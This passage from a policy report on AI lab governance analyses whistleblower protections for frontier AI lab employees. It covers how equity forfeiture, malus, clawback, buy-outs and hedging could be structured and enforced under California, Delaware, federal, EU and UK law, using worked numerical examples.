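None of these news reports mentions what happened to the researchers' equity. Under ordinary terms, they would have kept the vested portion and lost the rest.

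### What the law covers

The three researchers may have little legal protection. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said California law protects employees who go to the government or someone inside the company, but not those who go to a private safety group or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't cover private groups, and reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

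California's frontier AI law, SB 53, now protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, such as a lab ignoring its own safety framework. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report dangers that break no law, but only if the danger comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't count, and that the law doesn't cover contractors.

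A lab that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, while the example employee's unvested units are worth 180 times that. The employee can also sue for damages or ask a court to stop the retaliation, and these options probably deter labs more than the fine does. According to the text on FindLaw, the law bars contracts that prevent covered staff from making these reports.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but it is still a bill. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no progress since the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025. That June, two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that broader attempts to pass binding AI safety rules stalled in Congress in September.

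The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers contractors and former employees, and reports made inside the company, to regulators or to Congress. It also covers reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recommends deleting the quoted words. If they stay, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a lab could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

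In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU rules, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer reprisals at work. It doesn't generally cover dangers that no rule addresses, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. British law protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not a rule addresses it. This matters for Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

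| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers lawful but dangerous conduct | For some safety staff, above a very high threshold | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules |
| Unvested shares | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but bans causing financial loss |
| Access to tender offers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but bans discrimination after employment ends | Not mentioned, but bans causing financial loss |
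| Reward for reporting | None | None | None required |

A court might well treat cancelled units or exclusion from a tender offer as retaliation under any of these laws, but employees can't be sure it will. Gitau and colleagues describe US case law on unvested equity as unsettled.

The federal bill would give a successful whistleblower their job back and twice their lost pay. After a year out of work, the example employee would receive $600,000 if lost pay means salary alone, or $1.8 million if it also includes the 6,000 units that would have vested that year. Sayidali and colleagues think adding one sentence to the bill, naming the loss of equity as retaliation, would settle the matter.

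### What the labs promise

Staff at most labs would also find it hard to learn what their employer promises whistleblowers. By December 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French lab Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies.

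OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as quite general, with few specific guarantees. The lack of guarantees matters because OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will.

Anthropic published its policy without a scandal prompting it to. The policy bans retaliation and lets staff report anonymously, and it seems to let outside research partners use the same channel. Anthropic also committed to internal and external reviews of whether it complies with the policy. However, the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. Other misconduct is covered by separate policies that were not public at the time.

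Reports under Anthropic's policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Both have enormous stakes in the company, so an employee who thinks a launch should be stopped has to tell someone who could lose a great deal of money if it is. Sending a copy of each report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be an easy improvement. AIWI's summary mentions no guarantee about equity.

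SB 53 now requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff, give those who report monthly updates on the company's response, and brief the board every quarter. This helps, but employees still have reason to be wary. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported to their employer, as had 95% of those who suffered retaliation. The second figure suggests that an internal channel needs strong protections, though it partly reflects how many people start internally and so doesn't prove that internal reports are more dangerous.

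### Terms that protect equity

A lab could put these four terms in its award agreements:

> 1. If the company dismisses an employee within two years of a protected report, or treats them so badly that they resign, their unvested awards continue to vest on the original dates.
> 2. An independent trustee holds all unvested awards, and any vested shares that the employee cannot yet sell. The trustee cancels them only if the judging panel orders it.
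> 3. Former employees may sell in every tender offer at the same price and up to the same limit as current employees.
> 4. Nobody has to sign an exit agreement, or refrain from criticising the company, to keep or sell equity.

Protection should cover any safety concern that the employee reasonably believes is serious, whether or not the danger is illegal. Staff should be able to report it to managers, the board, the judging panel, a regulator or an outside assessor appointed by the lab. A written list should specify what they may share with the assessor. This would close the gap that Bullock described and make a dispute like Korbak's much easier to resolve.

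Continued vesting doesn't protect an employee from a fall in the share price that their own report causes. The table compares the options for the example employee, whom the lab dismisses after one year. It assumes the report cuts the share price by 20%.

| Terms | Value of the 18,000 unvested units | Loss | Still subject to malus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terms | $0 | $1,800,000 | Nothing left to cancel |
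| Continued vesting | $1,440,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
| Accelerated vesting | $1,440,000 | $360,000 | No |
| Continued vesting at the price before the report | $1,800,000 | $0 | Yes |

Accelerated vesting gives the employee all the units at once. This is simpler than continued vesting and helps someone who needs money for a lawyer, but the lab can no longer cancel the award if it later finds that the employee hid a failed test. Continued vesting is the better default, perhaps with a tenth of the units released immediately.

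Fixing the price removes the last $360,000 of loss, but employees could abuse it. Anthropic's shares fell 27% in their first few days of trading. An employee who filed a weak report just before such a fall would avoid a $486,000 loss. The lab should therefore offer the fixed price only if the panel finds the concern justified.

The trustee holds the units until the panel decides, so a dismissed employee doesn't have to sue the company to get them back, and the lab can't wear the employee down by delaying. At a listed lab, staff can usually move vested shares to their own broker, so the trustee needs to hold only the unvested awards.

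Equal access to tender offers matters most at labs that are still private. If OpenAI dismissed the example employee after one year and shut them out of tender offers, they would have no easy way to sell even the $600,000 of shares that had vested. Current employees who have made a report should also have equal access, since a manager could otherwise exclude them from an offer.

A lab would lose almost nothing from the ban on exit conditions, because employees would still have to protect model weights, customer data and trade secrets. Sayidali and colleagues note that agreements to keep quiet discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The lab should therefore tell every departing employee in writing what they are free to say. The SEC already penalises companies just for imposing agreements that could block reports to it, and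 fined one company $18 million.

These terms don't protect everyone fully. A visa holder who loses their job may have to leave the country, even if their equity keeps vesting. Keeping them on paid leave until the panel decides would help, and would cost $150,000 in salary over six months. Outside testers usually have no equity to protect, but the lab can cut off their access to its models. Their contracts could let the panel review any cutoff that follows a report.

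Someone in Coxon's position, who resigns over a general worry, would still lose everything unvested. A lab could let such people keep vesting for six more months, which would be worth $300,000 to the example employee. But almost anyone who leaves an AI lab could claim to be worried about AI, so in practice the lab would end up paying everyone who leaves. Dropping the six-month wait for new hires, as OpenAI has done, seems simpler.

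### Reports by staff who expect dismissal

Protection worth $1.8 million is also tempting to people who are about to lose their jobs for other reasons. An employee with poor reviews could file a safety report the day before a meeting with their manager. If they had a 20% chance of persuading the panel that the report caused their dismissal, filing it would be worth $360,000 on average.

The panel can deal with most such cases by asking whether the lab would have dismissed the employee anyway. Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume any action against an employee within 90 days of their report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise. A lab could adopt the same rule, except that if it had warned the employee in writing about their work before the report, the employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

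An employee's motive for reporting shouldn't affect whether they are protected. A resentful engineer may be right about an unsafe model, and people who feel secure in their jobs may have less reason to speak up. But employees should lose protection if they knowingly make a false report.

Equity protection should not exclude everyone whom the lab dismisses "for cause", meaning for misconduct. The lab decides what counts as misconduct, and in a company with strict rules on information, most people who work with outside evaluators have probably broken one. The panel should allow forfeiture only if the misconduct was serious and the lab has treated others the same way. In the OpenAI dispute, the panel would need to ask how the company had dealt with other staff who kept access to an inbox they no longer needed, or who spoke freely to contractors.

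Even so, the panel will sometimes reach the wrong decision. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns, and she denies the misconduct it alleged. A case like this could be hard to decide even if the witnesses on both sides were honest.

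A lab can afford some abuse of these protections. Suppose a lab of 3,000 people dismisses 60 a year for ordinary reasons, six of them file dubious reports, and three win and keep $1.2 million of units each. Those mistakes would cost $3.6 million a year, less than the $6 million a year in extra pay for the 200 people under the middle rule on coverage.

### How rewards work for fraud

Protecting equity means that a report costs the employee less, but it still gives them no financial reason to make one. American law does pay people for reporting fraud. Under the SEC's programme, set up by the Dodd-Frank Act:

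1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information about a breach of securities law.
2. The information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million.
3. The SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected.

In 2023 one person received about $279 million. An older law, the False Claims Act, similarly rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

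The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies sell a lot to the government, so their staff can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous cases. Healthcare may also differ in ways that make fraud easier for employees to spot, but the gap is large.

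The same study shows why people might want a reward. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives, they filed more lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The government investigated the lawsuits for longer and joined a higher share of them, and more ended in settlements. If the extra cases had been mostly worthless, we would expect the government to have joined a smaller share.

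Whistleblowers' tips led to nearly $53 billion of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023, about 70% of the total, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. That firm represents whistleblowers, and the government would presumably have found some of these frauds without the tips. Still, the evidence for rewards is considerably stronger than the evidence that bank pay rules reduce risk.

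### Why the same formula pays too little

The government can pay people who report fraud from the stolen money it recovers or the large fines it imposes, but a dangerous model may lead to neither. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and pays whistleblowers nothing. If California shared its fines at the SEC's highest rate, 30%, the example employee would get at most $300,000 for reporting one violation, which is one sixth of the $1.8 million of unvested units they could lose after a year. If California also adopted the SEC's threshold, the employee would get nothing, because the penalties have to exceed $1 million.

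| Penalty | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $6 million | $600,000 | $1,800,000 |
| $18 million | $1,800,000 | $5,400,000 |

The comparison is too simple, because neither the loss nor the award is certain. On money alone, reporting is worthwhile if

*r* × *A* > *p* × (1 − *k*) × *U*

where *A* is the award, *r* is the chance of receiving it, *U* is the value of the unvested units, *p* is the chance that the lab dismisses the employee for reporting, and *k* is the fraction of the units that protective terms would save. Suppose *r* is 25% and *p* is 50%. Without protective terms, the award would have to exceed $3.6 million. If the terms save 90% of the units, $360,000 is enough, not much more than 30% of California's maximum fine. Damage to the employee's career would raise both figures. A lab or a legislature with limited money should therefore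 protect equity before it pays for reports.

Staff at listed labs can already earn a large award in some cases. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that the federal bill offers no payments, but that AI employees may be able to seek awards under the Dodd-Frank Act if a listed company breaks securities law. If Anthropic misled investors about its safeguards and the SEC collected $50 million, the employee who reported it would receive between $5 million and $15 million. But the SEC pays for exposing lies to investors, not dangers to the public, so an employee would earn nothing for reporting that a lab's next model might be catastrophic if the lab had openly told investors so.

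### Who could fund larger awards

Higher fines are the most obvious source of money for awards. Gitau and colleagues suggest fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or about $680 million at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue. If a law set fines for safety breaches on the same scale, even an award of 10% of the fine would come to $68 million, far more than it would take to persuade an employee to speak. Such a law should therefore cap awards at a few million dollars.

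The labs could pay into a common fund for whistleblower awards, run by people with no stake in any of them. Ten awards a year of $3 million each would cost five labs $6 million each per year. A lab that trusts its own safety work might welcome this, since the reports would mostly expose problems at its rivals. But the labs could stop paying whenever a report embarrassed them, so they would need to commit several years' money in advance.

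An insurer has a more direct interest in the information. No mutual insurer for AI labs exists yet, but if one had $2 billion at stake, a $3 million award for learning that a lab had faked its tests would be cheap. The insurer could also act on the report at once by raising the lab's premium or withdrawing cover.

Charities could pay too, but a lab might sue a charity that paid the lab's staff to reveal confidential information. A charity would be safer paying for whistleblowers' lawyers and replacing their lost salary than offering to pay for documents.

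### False, late and leaked reports

False reports are probably a bigger problem for AI than the fraud studies suggest. An investigator can check whether a hospital billed for treatment that never took place, but experts may disagree for months about whether a model is dangerous. Someone could also bet that a listed lab's share price will fall, file an alarming report and leak it. Whoever runs the scheme should keep reports confidential, pay only after an investigation and refuse awards to anyone who has traded on the information.

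Awards based on the size of a fine can also reward waiting. An employee who reports a flaw before anyone gets hurt may receive nothing, while one who waits for a $100 million disaster could share in the penalty. The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. A scheme for AI could go further by basing the award on how dangerous the problem was and cutting it by a tenth for each month the employee knew about the problem and didn't report it. People who caused the problem should receive no award and rely instead on the protection for prompt self-reports.

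Large outside awards might also lead staff to skip internal channels, although a manager can often fix a problem in an afternoon. To counter this, the SEC dates employees' information from their internal report if they go to the SEC within 120 days, so they don't lose their place to someone who went there sooner.

Leaks are the most serious risk. The evidence for a safety concern may include details of how a lab protects its weights, or a model's instructions for making a pathogen. A foreign intelligence service could pose as a charity that rewards whistleblowers. Awards should therefore come only from a named public body or fund whose staff can handle such material securely, and only for reports made directly to it. Employees would then know to be suspicious of offers from anyone else.

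## Making forfeiture and clawback enforceable in law

A lab takes little legal risk by promising to protect a whistleblower's equity. But an employee who loses equity over a safety failure may well sue, and the lab then needs terms that a court will enforce.

Delaware law will often govern the award agreement, while California law protects many of the people who sign it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are both Delaware corporations based in San Francisco. The two states set different limits on forfeiture and clawback, so a drafter has to satisfy both.

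### Is the award a wage?

California's wage protections are unusually strong. An employer must pay all earned wages immediately when it dismisses someone, and generally within 72 hours when someone quits. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid, and section 219 prevents employees from signing these rights away.

Stock also counts as a wage under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker, had chosen to take 5% of his pay as company stock at a 25% discount, which would vest after two years if he still worked there. He resigned before any of it vested, lost all 82 shares, and argued that the company had kept wages he had earned.

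The court held that Schachter had never earned the shares. Employees earn incentive pay only when they meet its conditions, and he had not stayed the two years he agreed to. Vacation pay is different because employees earn it day by day as they work.

A lab should therefore make keeping to the safety terms a condition of earning the award. The employee in the worked example has 6,000 vested units after a year and 18,000 unvested ones. If each unit vests only when the employee has stayed and kept to the safety terms, cancelling the 18,000 takes away nothing they have earned. The 6,000 shares from the vested units are wages the lab has already paid, so demanding them back conflicts with section 221. This is the main legal reason to prefer malus to clawback.

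A lab could try calling vested shares an advance that the employee earns only when a clawback period ends. In *Steinhebel v. Los Angeles Times* (2005), a California appeals court let an employer recover advances on commissions when customers soon cancelled their subscriptions. It is unsettled whether a court would accept the same approach for shares that an employee has owned for two years and paid tax on.

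Malus also carries some legal risk. Schachter lost his stock because he chose to resign. California courts dislike employers making staff pay for ordinary business losses, and in *Kerr's Catering* (1962) the state's Supreme Court stopped a company from deducting cash shortages from commissions. A judge might treat malus for an honest mistake, or a group penalty, the same way, but malus for hiding a failed test looks much safer.

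### California's 2026 limits on repayment

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) made clawback harder still. In contracts signed since 1 January 2026, an employer can't require workers to pay it a debt, or impose a "penalty, fee, or cost" on them, if their employment ends. Each worker whose contract breaks this rule can recover $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A lab that put a banned term in the contracts of 3,000 California staff could owe them at least $15 million.

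The wording of the trigger therefore matters a lot. A clause that makes anyone dismissed for a safety failure return their shares probably breaks this law. One that requires repayment after a panel's finding, whether or not the employee stays, is more likely to comply.

Cancelling unvested units is probably still allowed because, as Mayer Brown's *A Deeper Dive Into California's New Limitations on "Stay or Pay" Clauses* (2026) points out, the employee doesn't have to pay anything. A&O Shearman's *AB 692* likewise expects any effect on forfeiture to fall mainly on vested awards. But Cooley's *New California Law Restricts Ability to Compel Repayments From Employees Upon Termination* (2025) lists whether the law covers equity at all as an unanswered question.

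The law has an exception for sign-on payments, but it is too narrow to help much. It covers only money that is paid at the start of a job and not tied to specific job performance, and it limits the repayment period to two years. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, according to Proskauer's *New Restrictions on California's Stay or Pay Provisions* (2026).

### Will a court enforce the condition?

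Courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty, meaning a sum payable for breach of contract that is out of proportion to the likely harm. If an employee hides a test result, nobody is hurt, and the lab cancels $1.8 million of the employee's units, the employee will probably argue that the cancellation is a penalty.

The Delaware courts addressed whether forfeiture is enforceable in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024). Six partners left the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald and joined competitors within a year. Their agreement made certain payments, spread over four years, conditional on their not competing. The firm withheld amounts ranging from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million.

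A lower court found the restriction unreasonable, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. It reasoned that the firm owed the partners the money only if they did not compete. Withholding it was therefore not a punishment for breaking a promise, and the rule against penalties did not apply.

The court relied partly on a statute that lets partnership agreements include penalties and forfeitures, which left doubt about whether its ruling applied to ordinary employees. Chief Justice Seitz (2024) removed much of that doubt in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*. Rutledge, a plant manager earning $109,000 a year, had left LKQ, a car-parts company, for a competitor. LKQ wanted the proceeds of his stock awards from the previous eight years, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

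Answering a question from a federal appeals court, Seitz wrote that the Cantor rule also covers restricted stock units, even if the employee has already sold the shares. He did not decide what would happen if a clawback reached so far back and caused such hardship that an unsophisticated employee had no real choice.

Both rulings concern competition and may not apply to safety. They rest partly on the idea that someone who resigns to join a rival has considered what they will lose and accepted it. An employee whom a panel finds careless has made no such choice, and a dismissed employee did not leave voluntarily. The rulings' reasoning about conditions on payment applies more easily to safety, because a lab can make payment depend on honest reporting as well as on not competing.

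The law is also unsettled on whether a court would treat a safety panel's finding as final. Cantor's agreement let its managing partner decide in good faith whether a former partner had broken certain other obligations. The court decided the case on the competition condition alone, so it did not test that power.

Delaware judges can also excuse an employee from a condition if it was not a material part of the deal and enforcing it would cause a disproportionate loss. In *Thompson Street Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Sonova United States Hearing Instruments*, Justice Valihura (2025) applied this principle to the sale of a group of hearing clinics. The buyer could claim on a $7.75 million fund only if it gave proper notice with the available evidence attached, but it attached none. Valihura held that the word "unless" created a true condition, but sent the case back for the lower court to decide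 whether to excuse the buyer.

A lab should therefore use the word "unless", state that the safety conditions are a material part of the bargain, and make the loss proportionate to the failure. A court might well excuse an evaluator who would otherwise lose $1.8 million for filing a form late.

Cancelling an award does not necessarily free the employee from other promises in the same agreement, such as confidentiality. Mayer Brown's *Decision Alert* (2026) describes a company that dismissed an executive for setting up a competitor and cancelled his vested and unvested units. He argued that the cancellation left him with nothing in return for his promise not to compete. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (2026) quotes its reasoning that "consideration is measured at the time of contracting",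 which means the court looks at what each side offered when they signed.

### When California law applies instead

A California employee may be able to avoid Delaware law. Under section 925 of the Labor Code, an employer generally can't make someone who mainly lives and works in California accept another state's law or courts for a dispute that arises in California. This rule doesn't apply if the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate those terms.

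A lab could pay for the lawyers, which would cost $1 million for 200 covered staff at an assumed $5,000 each. Staff who had a lawyer would also find it harder to argue later that they had not understood the terms. Providing lawyers might not be enough to make clawback enforceable, though, because A&O Shearman reads the legislature's analyses as suggesting that a choice-of-law clause generally can't remove the 2026 law's protections.

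California also voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Its courts have long treated a forfeiture for competing as the same kind of restraint, so the main Delaware rulings are least useful there. A lab should keep its safety conditions in a separate clause from anything that penalises joining a rival, because a court that rejects one might otherwise reject both.

### Can the lab reach the money?

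Winning a clawback claim is of little use if the employee has already spent the money. The table compares the ways a lab can get the money.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling unvested units | The lab never delivers the shares | Reaches nothing that has vested |
| Escrow | An independent agent holds shares for a set period | May amount to withholding earned wages |
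| Repurchase right | The lab buys shares back at a price set in the contract | At a price of zero, it is clawback under another name |
| Control of tender offers | A private lab stops the employee from selling | Easy to use against critics, and ends when the lab lists |
| Lawsuit | The lab sues for the shares or the sale proceeds | Section 221, and the money may be gone |

Escrow is the best choice for shares the lab no longer holds. Citigroup's plan similarly had the company hold employees' shares until they vested. In the hearing-clinic sale, the buyer could recover only from the escrow fund. A lab could copy that limit and promise never to pursue an employee's house or savings, which should make the terms easier to accept.

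An employee whose equity is repurchased at the market price loses no money, only their stake in future growth. Repurchase at a lower price penalises them, and A&O Shearman warns that the 2026 law may cover repurchase rights that apply when someone leaves.

A lab that may have to sue should also specify what the employee would owe. Rutledge's agreement required him to repay the proceeds from selling his shares. If a lab demanded the shares' current value, and the price had tripled since the sale, the example employee would owe $1.8 million for 6,000 shares they had sold for $600,000. The lab can't rely on a court to supply missing terms. LKQ also sued Rutledge for unjust enrichment, a claim that he had unfairly kept a benefit, and lost that claim because a written contract already covered the matter.

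### Tax on deferred and recovered pay

Suppose the example employee pays 45% tax, or $270,000, on the $600,000 of units that vest in the first year. If the lab then claws back the full $600,000, the employee has to find $270,000 elsewhere. Section 1341 of the US tax code gives relief for some repayments above $3,000, but it may not help an employee who is repaying because of their own misconduct. A lab should probably recover only what the employee kept after tax, plus any tax they later get back.

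An employee can usually postpone tax on shares only while there is a "substantial risk of forfeiture". The California Supreme Court noted that employees would probably lose this tax deferral if they could keep the value of unvested stock when they resign. Under Treasury regulations, the chance of losing shares on dismissal for cause does not count as a substantial risk.

If a lab lets departing employees keep deferred shares, subject only to malus, the employees may owe tax years before they can sell. If an employee has 6,000 shares, for example, the lab could let them sell 2,700 to pay the tax and hold the other 3,300 in escrow.

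The lab could instead promise to pay cash or deliver shares later. Section 409A of the tax code covers many such promises. It requires the payment date or event to be set in advance, and it restricts early payment. If the terms break these rules, the employee generally owes income tax at once, a further 20% tax and interest, according to Mayer Brown. At the same 45% income tax rate, the employee would owe $130,000 plus interest on a $200,000 award, even if the lab made the mistake.

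These rules affect several parts of a safety scheme:

- A lab can't decide later to pay a dismissed whistleblower early. The original terms have to provide for it.
- Ordinary restricted stock units usually escape section 409A if the company delivers the shares by 15 March of the year after they vest. A long freeze during an investigation could miss that date, so the terms need to deal with it from the start.
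- If the lab puts deferred pay in a trust that its creditors can't touch, the employee may owe tax as soon as the risk of forfeiture ends. If creditors can reach the trust, the tax can wait, but the employee could lose the money if the lab fails.

Tax law and wage law can also conflict. A lab might require an employee who has met every performance target to stay until the payment date, so that the pay remains at risk of forfeiture. A&O Shearman warns that under the 2026 law a court might view such pay as already earned and paid late.

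### Changing grants that staff already hold

A lab can add conditions to future grants fairly easily. In *Schachter*, the California Supreme Court said an employer may change pay terms for future work, and that employees who keep working after notice have accepted the change. But the change must not break a law or an existing contract. A signed award agreement is a contract, so a lab would normally need the example employee's consent to add a safety condition to their 18,000 unvested units.

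Getting employees to consent to a malus clause could be expensive. When Anthropic listed, its staff held about $85 billion of units that had not met their service condition. If everyone wanted 2% more stock in return for accepting the clause, the total cost would be $1.7 billion. The same 2% for 200 people with average holdings would cost about $64 million. The lab should not get consent by threatening to exclude people from tender offers, which would repeat the worst feature of OpenAI's exit agreements before 2024.

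Amending an old agreement also carries legal risks. Mayer Brown warns that a court may treat a contract amended since January 2026 as a new one, which would bring any repayment terms under the new law. A condition added later also generally doesn't postpone the date the employee owes tax.

A simpler approach is to leave old grants alone and put the safety clause in each new one. If staff receive a four-year grant every year, every unvested unit will carry the clause four years after the change. Until then, early employees with large old grants have the least at risk.

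### What changes when a lab lists

Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta are now listed, while OpenAI is still private. A listed company must have a policy for recovering executives' pay after it corrects its accounts, or the exchange can delist it. This rule applies even to companies the exchange treats as "controlled" because one holder has most of the votes, such as Anthropic.

The compulsory policy does not cover an award that depends only on time and safety, as Moore explains in *Framework of Dodd-Frank Act "Clawback" Policy (Finally) Coming into Focus*. The policy's formula also does not deduct any tax the executive has paid, so copying it would create the $270,000 problem described above.

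A listed lab can add safety triggers to the same policy, but federal rules don't require them. Before California's 2026 law passed, the law firm Ogletree Deakins warned that it could limit clawback policies that, like this one, go beyond federal requirements.

Private companies often issue units that vest only after both a period of service and a listing or sale. An employee with three years' service may therefore own no shares until the day the company lists, when three years' worth vest at once. A lab that wants staff to accept malus on these units has to ask them before it lists.

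SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rulings may not govern its awards. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2014 that a forfeiture clause in one of Exxon Mobil's pay plans was not a non-compete, but left open whether such clauses could still be unreasonable restraints of trade.

### How the UK differs

British law allows clawback more readily, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. The Employment Rights Act 1996 lets an employer deduct money from wages if the contract allows it or the worker has agreed in writing beforehand. In *Cavendish Square v. Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. A lab's interest in honest safety results should count as legitimate.

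The employer still has to use its discretion rationally and in good faith, and it normally needs the employee's consent to change an existing grant. Tax is also less of an obstacle. In *HMRC v. Martin* (2014), a tribunal gave tax relief to an employee who had repaid part of a signing bonus.

### One clause and four questions

> A unit vests on its scheduled date only if the employee still works for the company and has not knowingly hidden a failed safety test. The judging panel decides whether the employee has knowingly hidden one. If the panel finds that a unit vested after the employee did so, the employee must return the share, or the after-tax proceeds of selling it, even if they have left the company.

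Suppose the panel finds at the end of the first year that the example employee hid a failed test six months in, and that they have sold all 6,000 vested shares at $100 each. Under the clause, the employee keeps the proceeds from the 3,000 shares that vested before the test, because they had met the condition at the time. They owe $165,000 for the 3,000 that vested afterwards, which is the $300,000 sale proceeds less 45% tax, and they forfeit the other 18,000 units.

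| Question | Cancelling 18,000 unvested units | Recovering $165,000 for 3,000 sold shares |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an earned wage? | Probably not, after *Schachter* | Unsettled. The lab can argue that the employee never met the condition |
| Will a court enforce the condition? | Probably, though no ruling above tests a safety condition | Possibly in Delaware after *LKQ*, doubtful in California |
| Can the lab reach the money? | Yes, it never delivered the shares | Only by suing, unless the shares or proceeds are in escrow |
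| Can the lab add the clause to an existing grant? | Only with consent | Only with consent, and the amendment may bring in the 2026 law |

The repayment term in the last sentence of the clause adds $165,000 to a $1.8 million penalty and creates most of the legal risk. If a court decided that the term broke the 2026 law, including it in 3,000 contracts could cost the lab $15 million, compared with $100,000 for 20. A lab could reasonably give everyone the malus terms and limit the repayment term to the 20 or so people who approve training runs and releases, each represented by their own lawyer.

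## Preventing buy-outs, hedging and pay shifts that undo the scheme

Even enforceable forfeiture terms achieve nothing if a new employer, an insurer or the lab's own board makes up the employee's loss. A lab can also shrink its scheme over time by moving pay into forms it can't cancel, as banks did under the EU's bonus cap.

### When a new employer replaces the pay

After a year, the employee in the worked example has $1.8 million of unvested units. If they have hidden a failed test, they can resign before anyone finds out and join a rival that replaces those units with $1.8 million of its own stock, which is called a buy-out. The old lab then has nothing to cancel, and the new lab has no reason to cancel its grant. Meta's 2025 offers to researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic included buy-outs of the equity they would forfeit, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

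The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority considered four remedies for banks in its consultation paper *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016):

- It could ban buy-outs, but banks said this would put them at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.
- It could make the old employer keep a leaver's awards alive. Banks objected that staff would have less reason to stay, and that they would still have to buy out people hired from unregulated firms.
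- It could rely on clawback, which reaches only the pay that vested before the employee left.
- It could apply malus to the replacement award.

It chose the last option. Under the final rules, which the Prudential Regulation Authority's policy statement applied to contracts from January 2017, a buy-out works like this:

1. The employee asks the old bank for a statement of their unvested pay and the terms attached to it.
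2. The new bank may replace no more than the total on the statement, and its contract must let it cut the award later. The regulator also expects the new award to vest no faster than the old one.
3. The new bank tells the old bank about the buy-out.
4. If the old bank finds grounds for malus, it sends the new bank a reduction notice.
5. The new bank cuts the award by that amount, without judging the case again.

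The regulator worried that large banks might use malus to stop staff from joining rivals. A leaver's former bank therefore has to act fairly, hear their side and treat them like current staff. It can't cut the award merely because its own results got worse. Labs would need stronger safeguards, since some researchers leave to criticise their employer. The judging panel should issue any reduction notice, not the managers the researcher criticised.

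The system depends on employers cooperating, and Computershare explains that the law compels them to only when both are covered by the same rules. No such rules cover AI labs, so a rival can offer replacement stock with no safety conditions.

A lab acting alone could adopt the second option and let leavers keep their deferred safety awards, subject to malus. A rival hiring them would then have no forfeited awards to replace. The rival could still promise to make up any later cut under malus, but few companies would want to agree in writing to cover a penalty for, say, hiding a failed test.

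### Hedges, loans and insurance

An employee can also keep an award and pay someone else to take the risk. If the example employee bought options to sell 24,000 shares at $100 each, a fall to $80 would cost them only the price of the options. This defeats the purpose of paying bank employees in shares, but the effect at a lab is more mixed, because the hedge removes the $480,000 loss that discourages an evaluator from recommending a delay. The hedge doesn't protect them from malus, since they would still lose any units the lab cancelled.

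An employee who bought put options on more shares than they owned would profit from bad news, and buying them after seeing a failed test would probably be insider trading. It is safer for a lab to ban personal hedging and pay its evaluators in cash.

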